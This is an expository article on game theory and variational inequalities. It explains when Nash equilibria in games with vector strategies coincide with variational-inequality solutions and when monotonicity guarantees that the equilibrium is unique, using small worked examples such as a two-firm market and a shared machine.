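# Variational inequalities, P-functions and the uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in games with vector strategies

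## What is a game with vector strategies, and what is a variational inequality?

In mathematics, a game is a situation in which several decision-makers, called players, each choose an action, called a strategy, and each player's result depends on what the others choose. In the simplest models, a strategy is a single number, such as a price or a quantity. Often it is a list of numbers, called a vector. For example, a firm sets an output for every product it sells, and a radio transmitter spreads its power over many frequencies. A game in which players choose vectors is a game with vector strategies.

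A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can do better by changing only their own. A game may have one equilibrium, many, or none. To find out which, mathematicians often rewrite the equilibrium problem as a variational inequality, a single condition on the strategies of all the players. Variational inequalities came from mechanics, where Antonio Signorini asked in 1959 what shape an elastic body takes when it rests on a rigid surface. Guido Stampacchia and others built the theory in the 1960s for partial differential equations. Nagurney (2017), in *Variational Inequality Theory*, dates the breakthrough for problems with finitely many variables to 1980, when Dafermos recognised that Smith's 1979 equilibrium conditions for road traffic were a variational inequality.

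### Players, costs and strategy sets

The game has N players, numbered 1 to N. Player i chooses a vector x^i, with n_i entries, from a strategy set K^i and tries to minimise a cost J^i, which depends on x^i and on the other players' choices. This also covers games in which players maximise profit, since maximising profit is the same as minimising its negative. The vector x = (x^1, …, x^N) stacks all the players' choices.

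Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, describe a case that is easy to picture. Each player decides how much to engage in two activities, A and B, say crime and education, with limits on each activity and on the total. Suppose hours cannot be negative and the player has ten of them. Then K^i is the triangle of points (x_A, x_B) with x_A ≥ 0, x_B ≥ 0 and x_A + x_B ≤ 10. (If the player had to use up the ten hours exactly, x_B would always be 10 − x_A and the vector would be a single number in disguise.)

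Suppose the player's cost is ½(x_A² + x_B²) − 8x_A − 6x_B. The 8 and the 6 measure how attractive each activity is. In Parise and Ozdaglar's model, these numbers depend on the efforts of the player's neighbours, which makes the problem a game. Without a limit on hours, the player would choose (8, 6), which takes fourteen hours. With only ten hours, the lowest-cost feasible choice is (6, 4). This is the player's best response, the strategy that minimises their cost given the strategies of the others. At a Nash equilibrium, every player plays a best response.

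*Foundations of Variational Inequalities* (Sakos, 2025) includes a small game that can be solved by hand, in which two firms sell the same good. The market price is 14 minus total output, and each unit costs 2 to make. If the firms produce q_A and q_B, firm A earns q_A(12 − q_A − q_B), so its best response to q_B is (12 − q_B)/2, or zero if that is negative. Firm B's best response is the same with q_A in place of q_B. Each firm's output is a best response to the other's only at (4, 4).

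The joint strategy set K contains every combination of strategies the players can choose. It is a product set, K = K^1 × … × K^N, when each player's options do not depend on what the others choose. For example, if two people have ten hours each, K is the product of two triangles. If they must share ten hours on one machine, K is not a product set, because each hour one person books is unavailable to the other. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) allows this kind of coupling, but most of the theory below requires a product set.

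Some of it needs the product set to be a box, which is a product of intervals, one for each coordinate. The triangle is not a box, since whether seven hours of activity A are feasible depends on how many hours go to B. So the two people with their own budgets have a product set that is not a box. This can happen only when strategies are vectors, because with single-number strategies each K^i is an interval and every product set is a box.

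### Why it matters whether there is only one

A model with several equilibria makes several predictions. Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, give a simple example from a market rather than a game. Two consumers with identical initial holdings trade two goods. One puts weight α on the first good and 1 − α on the second, and the other does the reverse. With logarithmic utility there is one equilibrium price, but with quadratic utility and α = 1/10 there are three. A modeller who had not checked for uniqueness might report one of the three as the answer.

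Multiple equilibria cause even more trouble in comparative statics, where economists change, say, a tax or a cost and compare the equilibrium before with the equilibrium after. If there are several equilibria after the change, it is unclear which one to use in the comparison. The abstract of *Multiplicity of equilibria and comparative statics* describes uniqueness conditions as "crucial" for such exercises, but the known ones as too restrictive to apply widely. This limitation may matter for games too.

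How much multiplicity matters depends on the prediction. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) examines models of firms entering and leaving a market, and simulates an entry subsidy at 10,000 parameter settings that have more than one equilibrium. The stable equilibria mostly come in pairs, with the two firms' roles swapped. The choice of equilibrium therefore hardly ever affects predictions about the market as a whole, such as how often it has two firms, but it can greatly affect predictions about which firm ends up in which position.

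Uniqueness also helps with computation. Bailey (2024) notes in *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* that several recent proofs that learning algorithms converge quickly in zero-sum games assume a single equilibrium, though he suspects the proofs can often do without this assumption. He studies games where payoffs add up over pairs of players and strategies are unbounded. He shows that when such a game has many equilibria, the time-average of play under a standard continuous-time gradient method converges to the equilibrium nearest the starting point. An observer can therefore still predict the average, but only if the players follow this method and the observer knows where they started.

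### The mathematical tools

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points lies in the set, and closed if it contains its own boundary. The triangle of hours is both convex and closed. A function is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph never goes below the graph. Such a function is bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom, and any point that is lowest among its neighbours is lowest overall.

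The gradient of a function is the vector of its partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. The Jacobian of a map that returns a vector is the matrix of the map's partial derivatives. Its entry in row k and column l is the rate at which the k-th output changes with the l-th input.

The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is positive when the angle between them is acute, zero when it is a right angle, and negative when it is obtuse.

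A square matrix A is positive definite if ⟨w, Aw⟩ > 0 for every non-zero vector w, which means that the angle between w and Aw is always less than a right angle. A need not be symmetric. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 5) and (−5, 1) is positive definite, because the terms 5w1w2 and −5w1w2 cancel and ⟨w, Aw⟩ equals w1² + w2².

The projection of a point onto a set K is the point of K nearest to it. Nagurney notes that exactly one such point exists when K is closed and convex. The best response (6, 4) above is the projection of (8, 6) onto the triangle, because the player's cost is half the squared distance to (8, 6) plus a constant.

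All the later conditions concern the gradient map of the game. For each player i, let F^i(x) be the gradient of J^i with respect to x^i only, with the other players' strategies held constant. The gradient map stacks these gradients into one vector, F(x) = (F^1(x), …, F^N(x)). Its name varies in the literature. Sakos calls it the pseudo-gradient, while Parise and Ozdaglar call it the game Jacobian, which can be confusing because F has its own Jacobian matrix, containing second derivatives of the costs.

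### The variational inequality

Take a closed convex set K and a map F that assigns to each point of K a vector of the same length. The variational inequality VI(K, F), in the form that Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025), in *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games*, state it, is the problem of finding a point x in K such that

⟨F(x), z − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in K.

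The vector z − x is the displacement from x to another feasible point z, so the inequality means that at a solution x, no feasible direction makes an obtuse angle with F(x). If F is the gradient of a cost, F(x) points uphill and any direction at an obtuse angle to it leads downhill. At a solution, therefore, no feasible direction leads downhill.

In one dimension K is an interval [a, b], F(x) is a number, and the condition becomes F(x)(z − x) ≥ 0 for all z between a and b. There are three cases:

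- If x lies strictly inside the interval, z − x can have either sign, so F(x) must be zero.
- If x = a, then z − x is never negative, and the condition asks only that F(a) ≥ 0.
- If x = b, then z − x is never positive, and the condition asks only that F(b) ≤ 0.

Firm A in the two-firm market illustrates all three cases. The derivative of its cost in its own output is F(q_A) = 2q_A + q_B − 12. When firm B produces 4 units, F is zero at q_A = 4, which is an interior solution. If firm B still produces 4 but firm A can make at most 3, the derivative at q_A = 3 is −2. Firm A would gain from producing more but cannot, so the upper endpoint is the solution. If firm A has no capacity limit and firm B produces 13 units, the price is at most 1 while each unit costs 2. The derivative at q_A = 0 is then +1, and the lower endpoint is the solution.

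*First-Order Optimality Conditions for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints* (2026) notes that when there are no constraints, the variational inequality reduces to the system of equations F(x) = 0. Every z is then feasible, including z = x − F(x). For this z, the inequality becomes −‖F(x)‖² ≥ 0, so F(x) must be zero.

In more dimensions the boundary has faces and corners, and the budget example shows what happens on a face. The gradient of the player's cost is (x_A − 8, x_B − 6). At (6, 4) it equals (−2, −2), which is nonzero because the player would like more of both activities. For any feasible z, the inner product of this gradient with z − x is 2(10 − z_A − z_B), which is non-negative because of the budget. Trading an hour of A for an hour of B moves the player along the budget line, at a right angle to the gradient, so the cost does not change to first order. Cutting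 back on both activities moves the player at an acute angle to the gradient, so the cost goes up.

Nagurney states that x solves VI(K, F) exactly when x is the projection onto K of x − γF(x), for any positive number γ. In other words, if you take a step from x against F and then move to the nearest point of K, you return to x. From (6, 4), the step leads to (6 + 2γ, 4 + 2γ), which is outside the triangle, and the nearest point of the triangle is (6, 4) again. Many algorithms for solving variational inequalities start from a point that is not a solution and repeat this step and projection.

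So far F has come from one decision-maker's cost, and the variational inequality has been the familiar optimality condition for minimising a convex function. It is more useful when there are several decision-makers. In a game, the pieces of F come from different cost functions, and usually no single function has F as its gradient. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) states that no such function exists if the Jacobian of F is not symmetric. The problem then lies outside ordinary minimisation, but the variational inequality still makes sense. Let K be the product of the strategy sets and F the gradient map. If the costs are smooth and each is convex in its own player's strategy, the solutions of the variational inequality are the Nash equilibria of the game. The next section gives the proof.

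### The four-variable game

A small example will serve throughout. There are two players, and each chooses two numbers. Player 1 chooses (x1, x2) at cost

½(x1² + x2²) + c·x1·y2,

and player 2 chooses (y1, y2) at cost

½(y1² + y2²) + e·y1·x2.

The numbers c and e are fixed and may have either sign. If the strategies are again efforts in two activities, each unit of player 2's effort in the second activity adds c to player 1's cost per unit of effort in the first. Likewise, each unit of player 1's effort in the second activity adds e to player 2's cost per unit of effort in the first. Parise and Ozdaglar's model of two activities includes such cross-effects among many other terms, but here they are the only link between the players.

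Player 1 differentiates the first cost in x1 and x2, and player 2 differentiates the second in y1 and y2. Stacking the results gives the gradient map

F = (x1 + c·y2, x2, y1 + e·x2, y2).

Its Jacobian is the same at every point:

| | x1 | x2 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + c·y2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | c |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y1 + e·x2 | 0 | e | 1 | 0 |
| y2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix is symmetric only if c and e are both zero. The entry across the diagonal from c is zero because the term c·x1·y2 appears only in player 1's cost. Player 2 controls y2 but ignores this term when choosing it, since player 2 minimizes only its own cost.

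The strategy sets K^1 and K^2 can be any closed convex sets in the plane, such as boxes, triangles or the whole plane. Later sections test each uniqueness condition on this game for various values of c and e.

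## When are Nash equilibria exactly the solutions of a variational inequality?

*Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues, 2012) gives the following conditions for the Nash equilibria of a game to be exactly the solutions of its variational inequality.

Let K be the product of the strategy sets K^i, each of which is non-empty, closed and convex. Suppose that each cost J^i is continuously differentiable and convex in x^i, whatever the other players choose. Then x is a Nash equilibrium if and only if x solves VI(K, F).

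Each player's cost has to be convex only in that player's own strategy. In the four-variable game, the term c·x1·y2 is not convex in x1 and y2 together, but it is linear in x1 for any fixed y2, so the theorem applies for every c and e.

### The proof

Start from a Nash equilibrium x. Pick a player i and any other strategy z^i in K^i. Because K^i is convex, it contains the whole segment from x^i to z^i, so the player could move a small way along it. Such a move cannot lower the player's cost, since x^i is a best response. The rate of change of the cost at the start of the segment is therefore non-negative. That rate is ⟨F^i(x), z^i − x^i⟩, so

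⟨F^i(x), z^i − x^i⟩ ≥ 0 for every z^i in K^i.

For any z in K, each piece z^i lies in K^i because K is a product set, so the inequality above holds for each player. Adding the N inequalities gives ⟨F(x), z − x⟩ ≥ 0, which is the variational inequality.

For the other direction, suppose that x solves VI(K, F). For any player i and any strategy z^i in K^i, let z be x with player i's block replaced by z^i. Then z lies in K, so ⟨F(x), z − x⟩ ≥ 0. The other players' terms in this product are zero, which leaves ⟨F^i(x), z^i − x^i⟩ ≥ 0. Ansari and Khan (2003) use the same substitution in *Relatively B-pseudomonotone Variational Inequalities over Product of Sets* to split one inequality over a product set into a system with one inequality per player.

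It remains to show that x^i is a best response. The graph of a convex function never goes below its tangent plane, so player i's cost at z^i is at least J^i(x) + ⟨F^i(x), z^i − x^i⟩. The second term is non-negative, so player i's cost at z^i is at least J^i(x). This holds for every player and every z^i, so x is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses the convexity of the costs only in this last step, to show that a solution of the inequality is an equilibrium. It uses the full product structure only to show that an equilibrium solves the inequality, because every z in K must then split into moves that the players could make one at a time. So the variational inequality can have solutions that are not equilibria if the costs are not convex, and some equilibria can fail to solve it if the players share a constraint.

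### Costs that are not convex

In one example game, a hider chooses x and a seeker chooses y, both between −1 and 1. The hider's cost, −(x − y)², is concave in x, while the seeker's cost, (x − y)², is convex in y.

This game has no Nash equilibrium, because the seeker's only best response is y = x, and the hider then does better by moving to an end of the interval. But both components of the gradient map equal 2(y − x), which is zero whenever x = y. Every point (a, a) therefore solves the variational inequality, even though x = a is the hider's worst response to y = a.

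Pang and Scutari (2012), in *Joint Sensing and Power Allocation in Nonconvex Cognitive Radio Games*, call a point that satisfies all the players' first-order conditions a quasi-Nash equilibrium. They needed the idea for a model in which radio users share licensed frequencies and each user chooses a sensing time, detection thresholds and power levels. The objectives and some of the constraints are non-convex. Pang and Scutari attach a multiplier to each non-convex constraint, treat the multipliers as extra variables, and let the convex constraints define the feasible set. No joint constraint then links the variables, so the separate conditions add up to one variational inequality, as in the proof above.

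The prefix "quasi" is used because a quasi-Nash equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. In their model, every Nash equilibrium is a quasi-Nash equilibrium under mild constraint qualifications, which are regularity conditions on the constraint functions. Without them, the first-order conditions may fail even at an optimum. Arefizadeh and Nedić keep the strategy sets convex and define a quasi-Nash equilibrium directly as a solution of VI(K, F). The first half of the proof then shows that every Nash equilibrium is quasi-Nash without any constraint qualification.

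Under extra conditions, a solution of the variational inequality is a local or full Nash equilibrium. *Four Lectures on Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems in Finite Dimensions* (Pang, 2019) gives a second-order test: if each player's problem curves upwards in every direction along which its cost is flat to first order, the point is a local Nash equilibrium, so no player can lower its cost by a small deviation. Arefizadeh and Nedić obtain a full Nash equilibrium from a condition of Polyak–Łojasiewicz type. In its simplest form, without constraints, the condition requires that a player's cost exceed its minimum by at most a constant multiple of the squared length of the gradient, so the cost is at its minimum wherever the gradient is zero. The hider satisfies neither this condition nor Pang's.

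Arefizadeh and Nedić also mention that weaker equilibria are worth studying because people with limited rationality tend to settle for options that are better than those nearby. This supports local Nash equilibria but not every quasi-Nash equilibrium, since the hider at (a, a) would gain from even a tiny step.

### Costs with corners

A convex cost has no gradient at a corner, such as the one |x| has at zero, so a subgradient replaces it. A vector g is a subgradient at a point if the plane of slope g through that point on the graph stays on or below the graph. Where a convex function is differentiable, its gradient is the only subgradient. At zero, the subgradients of |x| are all the numbers from −1 to 1.

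According to Pang, x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player i has some subgradient g^i of J^i in x^i such that ⟨g^i, z^i − x^i⟩ ≥ 0 for all feasible z^i. It is enough for one subgradient to satisfy the inequality, but it must do so for every feasible z^i. Stacking the players' conditions gives a set-valued variational inequality, in which F(x) is a set of vectors.

Suppose, for example, that a player chooses a number x to minimize ½(x − y)² + |x|, where y is the other player's choice. If y = ½, the smooth part has slope −½ at x = 0. The subgradients of |x| at 0 are the numbers from −1 to 1, so one of them, ½, cancels this slope, and x = 0 is the best response. The same argument holds for every y between −1 and 1.

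The equivalence therefore still holds without differentiability, but uniqueness is harder to check because tests that use the Jacobian of F no longer apply at the corners.

### Constraints that the players share

The equivalence can fail when players share a constraint, even if every cost is smooth and convex. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) gives an example with two players who each choose one number. Player 1 has cost (x1 − 1)² and player 2 has cost (x2 − ½)², subject to the shared constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1. This is like two people sharing a machine that is free for one hour, when the first wants the full hour and the second wants half an hour.

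Player 1's best response is to take 1, or whatever player 2 leaves if that is less. Player 2's best response is to take ½, or whatever player 1 leaves if that is less. So the equilibria are all the points (a, 1 − a) with a between ½ and 1. These are generalised Nash equilibria, because no player can gain by switching to another strategy that is feasible given the others' strategies.

Let K be the half-plane x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and consider VI(K, F). The gradient map is F = (2x1 − 2, 2x2 − 1), which equals (2a − 2, 1 − 2a) at (a, 1 − a). Suppose player 1 takes t more and player 2 takes t less. The new point is still in K, and the inner product of F with this displacement is t(4a − 3). Since t can have either sign, the inequality requires a = ¾. The variational inequality therefore has the single solution (¾, ¼), and the game's other equilibria do not solve it.

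They are lost because the variational inequality must hold for moves that no player can make alone. Player 1 cannot take more until player 2 takes less. The proof fails here at the step that splits z into separate feasible moves.

The other half of the proof still holds. If K is convex and x solves VI(K, F), any change by one player that respects the shared constraint leads to another point of K, so the same argument shows that x is an equilibrium. Facchinei and Kanzow call an equilibrium that solves VI(K, F) a variational equilibrium, and note that many writers call it a normalised equilibrium.

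#### What the selected equilibrium means

A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which a player's lowest possible cost falls as a constraint is loosened. At (a, 1 − a), the shared constraint has multiplier 2 − 2a for player 1 and 2a − 1 for player 2. The two are equal only at a = ¾, where both are ½. *Solving equilibrium problems using extended mathematical programming* (2018) explains that players put the same marginal value on the shared resource at a variational equilibrium, while their values may differ at other equilibria.

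This suggests a way to reach the variational equilibrium. If an operator charges both people ½ per hour, the first person minimises (x1 − 1)² + ½x1 and takes ¾ of an hour, and the second takes ¼. Pang treats such an operator as an additional player who sets the prices. The shared constraint then no longer appears in the strategy sets, so the enlarged game has a product set and the equivalence theorem applies again.

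Without a common price, it is less clear why the players should end up at this equilibrium. Facchinei and Kanzow double player 2's cost and find that the variational equilibrium moves to (⅔, ⅓), even though the full set of equilibria stays the same because doubling a cost does not change a player's best responses. Which equilibrium is variational therefore depends on the units used to measure each player's cost, and those units may be arbitrary.

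Rosen's original definition allows for this. He multiplies each player's cost by a positive weight and calls x a normalised equilibrium if it solves the resulting variational inequality for some choice of weights. In the machine example, multiplying player 2's cost by r gives player 2 the amount r/(2 + 2r). Varying r over all positive numbers gives every equilibrium except the end points, (½, ½) and (1, 0). Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, interprets the weights as a division of the burden of meeting the shared constraint. Equal weights are the usual choice in games where each player is affected only by the average of all strategies, because everyone contributes equally to the average.

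But equal weights need not lead to an equal division. In Paccagnan's second example, both players choose numbers between 0 and 1 and F = (x1 − x2, x1 + 2x2). Without a shared constraint, (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. If the players must also satisfy x1 + x2 ≥ 1, every point on the line x1 + x2 = 1 with x1 ≥ ½ is an equilibrium. The solution of the variational inequality with equal weights is (1, 0), where player 1 provides everything.

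*Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) describes a driving game in which the variational equilibrium looks clearly wrong. Cars 1 and 2 race, car 3 wants car 1 to win, and car 2 cannot pass car 3. In the variational equilibrium, car 3 drives forward instead of blocking car 2, even though blocking would help car 1, because the common multiplier gives car 3 a reason to relax the constraint. A variational equilibrium is therefore best treated as one candidate among many, unless something in the situation, such as a market price, makes the players value the constraint equally.

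A proof that VI(K, F) has only one solution therefore establishes a unique Nash equilibrium only if K is a product set. With a shared constraint, the proof shows only that there is one variational equilibrium for the chosen weights.

#### Feasible sets that move

The inequality over a fixed set K also requires that the players face the same constraint and that K be convex in all their strategies jointly. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) points out that even bilinear constraints between two players usually violate joint convexity. Suppose two players choose non-negative numbers x1 and x2 that must satisfy x1·x2 ≤ 1. Once one player has chosen, the other can choose from an interval, but the joint set is not convex because it contains (3, ⅓) and (⅓, 3) but not their midpoint. Facchinei and Kanzow think that in practice joint convexity is likely to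 hold only for linear shared constraints.

A quasi-variational inequality handles the general case. Let K^i(x) be the set of strategies open to player i when the others play their parts of x, and let K(x) be the product of these sets. A solution is an x in K(x) such that ⟨F(x), z − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in K(x). If each K^i(x) is closed and convex and the costs are smooth and convex as before, the solutions are exactly the generalised Nash equilibria. The proof is the same, since K(x) is a product set for each fixed x.

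In the machine example, K(x) at (a, 1 − a) is the set of points with z1 ≤ a and z2 ≤ 1 − a. This set excludes the trade in which one person gives up time to the other, so all the equilibria are solutions again. But the problem is harder because the feasible set now depends on the unknown x, and Facchinei and Kanzow describe the theory of such problems as far less advanced than that of ordinary variational inequalities.

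### Potential games

In some games F is the gradient of a single function P, called a potential. When one player changes strategy, P changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. Parise and Ozdaglar credit Monderer and Shapley (1996) with introducing the approach.

If the costs are twice continuously differentiable and K is convex and has an interior, a potential exists exactly when the Jacobian of F is symmetric. The diagonal blocks are always symmetric, because each is the matrix of second derivatives of one player's cost in that player's own strategy. The Jacobian is therefore symmetric if, for every coordinate k of player i's strategy and every coordinate l of a different player j's strategy, the mixed second derivative of J^i with respect to these two coordinates equals that of J^j.

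The two-firm market from the previous section passes the test. Its gradient map is (2q_A + q_B − 12, q_A + 2q_B − 12), and both cross-derivatives are 1. A potential is

P = q_A² + q_B² + q_A·q_B − 12q_A − 12q_B,

which has its minimum at the equilibrium (4, 4). P is different from the sum of the firms' costs, which contains 2q_A·q_B. Minimising that sum would maximise joint profit, and total output would be 6 instead of 8. The firms behave as if they were minimising a common function, but the function does not measure their common interest.

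The four-variable game meets the condition only if c and e are both zero, because otherwise its Jacobian is not symmetric. In Parise and Ozdaglar's network games where each player chooses one number and has a quadratic cost, the condition requires a kind of symmetry in the network. If all players respond equally strongly to their neighbours, each player must influence a neighbour exactly as much as that neighbour influences them.

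*Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (2020) notes that when the test succeeds, finding an equilibrium reduces to optimising one function, the potential P. Any minimum of P over a product set is an equilibrium, since a player who could lower their own cost could lower P too. But the game can also have equilibria that are not minima of P. Suppose two players choose x and y between −1 and 1, with costs ½x² + 2xy and ½y² + 2xy. The potential is ½x² + ½y² + 2xy, which is smallest at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both are equilibria, and so is (0, 0), where P has a saddle point. Minimising P would miss (0, 0), but all three points solve the variational inequality.

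*A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) observes that when a game with a shared constraint has a potential, the variational equilibrium is a stationary point of the potential over the shared set. In the machine example, the potential P is (x1 − 1)² + (x2 − ½)², the squared distance from (x1, x2) to (1, ½), the point the two people would choose if there were enough time for both. The variational equilibrium (¾, ¼) is the projection of that point onto the feasible set, so each person gives up a quarter of an hour.

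### How the formulation developed

Economists were the first to study interdependent strategy sets. Facchinei and Kanzow trace this work to Debreu's 1952 paper on social equilibrium, which led to Arrow and Debreu's 1954 proof that a competitive economy has an equilibrium. Ichiishi objected in 1983 that these models are not games, because players who choose at the same time cannot know which of their strategies are feasible. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that the models are still useful for designing rules and protocols. In one of their examples, a single engineer, rather than the players, computes the equilibrium and assigns power levels to telephone lines accordingly.

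Variational inequalities developed separately. Paccagnan credits Stampacchia with naming them and cites his 1966 paper with Hartman. *Continuous and Discrete Systems for Quasi Variational Inequalities* (2025) credits Bensoussan with linking them to games with interdependent strategy sets. Bensoussan worked with infinite-dimensional strategies, and Pang's historical list includes his 1974 paper on Nash points and linear differential games. Gabay and Moulin studied the uniqueness and stability of Nash equilibria in 1980. Ansari and Khan cite Aubin's 1982 textbook for the formulation over a product set.

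Parise and Ozdaglar count Harker and Pang's 1990 survey among the seminal works on using variational inequalities to analyse equilibria. Harker's *Generalized Nash games and quasi-variational inequalities* (1991) compared the variational and quasi-variational forms for games with interdependent strategy sets. According to Facchinei and Kanzow, research on such games began to grow rapidly in the mid-1990s, when operations researchers took them up.

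## When does an equilibrium exist, and when does monotonicity make it unique?

In a game with smooth convex costs and a product set, the Nash equilibria are the solutions of VI(K, F). A solution exists if the strategy sets are bounded and F is continuous. Guaranteeing uniqueness takes a further condition on F. The classic one is monotonicity, which extends the idea of an increasing function to vectors.

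### Existence on bounded strategy sets

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a non-empty, convex, closed and bounded set in R^n to itself leaves at least one point fixed. In one dimension, this means that a continuous curve drawn across a square from its left side to its right side must meet the diagonal.

We apply the theorem to the map that sends each x in K to the projection of x − F(x) onto K. This projection is always in K, and the map is continuous if F is, because projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. So the map sends some point x to itself.

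That point solves the variational inequality by Nagurney's projection rule from the first section, with γ = 1. The rule holds because a point p of K is the projection of a point u onto K exactly when ⟨u − p, z − p⟩ ≤ 0 for every z in K, meaning that no point of K lies at an acute angle to u as seen from p. Substituting p = x and u = x − F(x) gives ⟨F(x), z − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in K.

The argument does not require convex costs or a product set. If players share a convex constraint, it proves that a variational equilibrium exists. In the hider-and-seeker game, it yields only the points (a, a), which are not equilibria. Sakos proves existence by applying Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to set-valued maps, to the players' best responses. That proof requires convex costs but no derivatives.

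Neither theorem gives a way to find the equilibrium. In the two-firm market, a firm's best response is never more than 6, so we can restrict both outputs to between 0 and 6. The map then sends (q_A, q_B) to the projection of (12 − q_A − q_B, 12 − q_A − q_B), and its fixed point is (4, 4). But repeating the map from (0, 0) alternates between (6, 6) and (0, 0) forever. A step one third as long reaches (4, 4) from (0, 0) in one iteration.

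### Monotonicity and the uniqueness proof

There are three grades of monotonicity. The map F is

- monotone on K if ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 for all x and y in K,
- strictly monotone if this inner product is positive whenever x and y differ,
- strongly monotone if it is at least α‖x − y‖² for some fixed α > 0.

When F is a function of one variable, monotone means that F never decreases, strictly monotone means that it always increases, and strongly monotone means that it increases at a rate of at least α. On any interval around 0, x³ is strictly but not strongly monotone, because its slope at 0 is 0.

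In a game, the inner product is a sum with one term per player. When the players move from y to x, player i's term is positive if the move raises that player's marginal cost of going further in the same direction. Monotonicity allows some players' terms to be negative, as long as the sum is not.

Strict monotonicity rules out a second solution. Suppose that x and y both solve VI(K, F). Since y is a feasible point, the inequality at x gives ⟨F(x), y − x⟩ ≥ 0. Since x is feasible too, the inequality at y gives ⟨F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0. Adding the two gives

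⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≤ 0,

which strict monotonicity allows only if x = y.

The proof requires only that K contain both points, so K can be a triangle, a disc or a set defined by a shared constraint. With a shared constraint, though, the proof covers only variational equilibria. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) warns that one should expect a continuum of equilibria in such games even when F is strongly monotone. Paccagnan's second example is a case of this.

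If F is monotone but not strictly monotone, there may be many solutions or none, but Scutari and colleagues note that the solutions always form a convex set. If x is a solution, monotonicity gives ⟨F(z), z − x⟩ ≥ ⟨F(x), z − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in K. Conversely, if ⟨F(z), z − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in K, then applying this to points z ever closer to x shows that x is a solution. For a fixed z, the inequality ⟨F(z), z − x⟩ ≥ 0 is linear in x, so it holds on a half-space, and the solution set is the intersection of K with all these half-spaces. A monotone game therefore cannot have exactly two or three equilibria, so the potential game in the previous section, with equilibria at (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), cannot be monotone.

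Strict monotonicity is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Sakos gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where each player chooses the probabilities of the three moves. The game is zero-sum, so the two terms of the inner product sum to zero for every pair of points. The game is therefore monotone but not strictly monotone, yet it has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability one third. Adding ½μ‖x^i‖² to each player's cost makes the game strongly monotone with constant μ.

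### Unbounded strategy sets

In a game with one player, who chooses any real number x at cost e^x, the gradient map is also e^x. This map is strictly increasing, so the game has at most one equilibrium, but it has none because the player can always lower the cost further toward zero by choosing a smaller x.

Bounding the strategy set does not help, because the solution then depends entirely on where the modeller puts the bound. Brouwer's theorem applies if x must lie between −10 and 10, but the solution is −10, and if the bounds are −100 and 100, it is −100.

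Strong monotonicity prevents this. If the cost is e^x + 0.005x², the gradient is e^x + 0.01x, which increases at a rate of at least 0.01, and the cost has its minimum at x ≈ −3.39. The general proof also truncates K to a bounded set, but it shows that the solution stays away from the boundary created by the truncation.

Let F be continuous and strongly monotone with constant α, and pick any point x₀ in K. For every x in K,

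⟨F(x), x − x₀⟩ ≥ ⟨F(x₀), x − x₀⟩ + α‖x − x₀‖² ≥ ‖x − x₀‖ · (α‖x − x₀‖ − ‖F(x₀)‖).

If x is further from x₀ than ‖F(x₀)‖/α, the right-hand side is positive. The direction from x to x₀ then makes an obtuse angle with F(x), so x is not a solution on any set that contains x₀.

We now restrict the problem to the points of K within some slightly larger distance of x₀. This smaller set is bounded, so the restricted problem has a solution x, which must lie strictly within that distance of x₀. For any z in K, however far away, a short enough move from x towards z stays in the smaller set, so its inner product with F(x) is non-negative. The full move from x to z is a positive multiple of the short one, so its inner product with F(x) is also non-negative, and x solves the original problem.

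The proof also shows that the solution is at most ‖F(x₀)‖/α from the chosen point x₀. In the two-firm market, α is 1, as the next test will show. If x₀ is (3, 3), the gradient map F is (−3, −3) there, so the equilibrium is at most 4.24 away. The actual distance is 1.41.

Parise and Ozdaglar work with strong monotonicity because it gives existence and uniqueness on any closed convex set, whereas Rosen assumed the set was bounded.

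### Testing monotonicity with second derivatives

Checking every pair of points directly is rarely practical, but the Jacobian of F gives a local test. Let w = x − y. Then F(x) − F(y) is the average of the Jacobian over the segment from y to x, applied to w. So ⟨F(x) − F(y), w⟩ is the average of ⟨w, Aw⟩, where A runs over the Jacobians on the segment.

The value of ⟨w, Aw⟩ depends only on the symmetric part of A, which is the average of A and its transpose. Over all vectors w of length one, its least value is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part. If K has an interior, the tests given by Scutari and colleagues are as follows:

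| Smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part | What follows for F |
|---|---|
| non-negative everywhere | monotone, and the converse holds |
| positive everywhere | strictly monotone, but the converse fails |
| at least α > 0 everywhere | strongly monotone with constant α, and the converse holds |

A strictly monotone function need not have a positive definite Jacobian everywhere. For example, x³ is strictly monotone, but its derivative is zero at the origin. In the two-firm market, the Jacobian of F has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with eigenvalues 1 and 3, so F is strongly monotone with constant 1.

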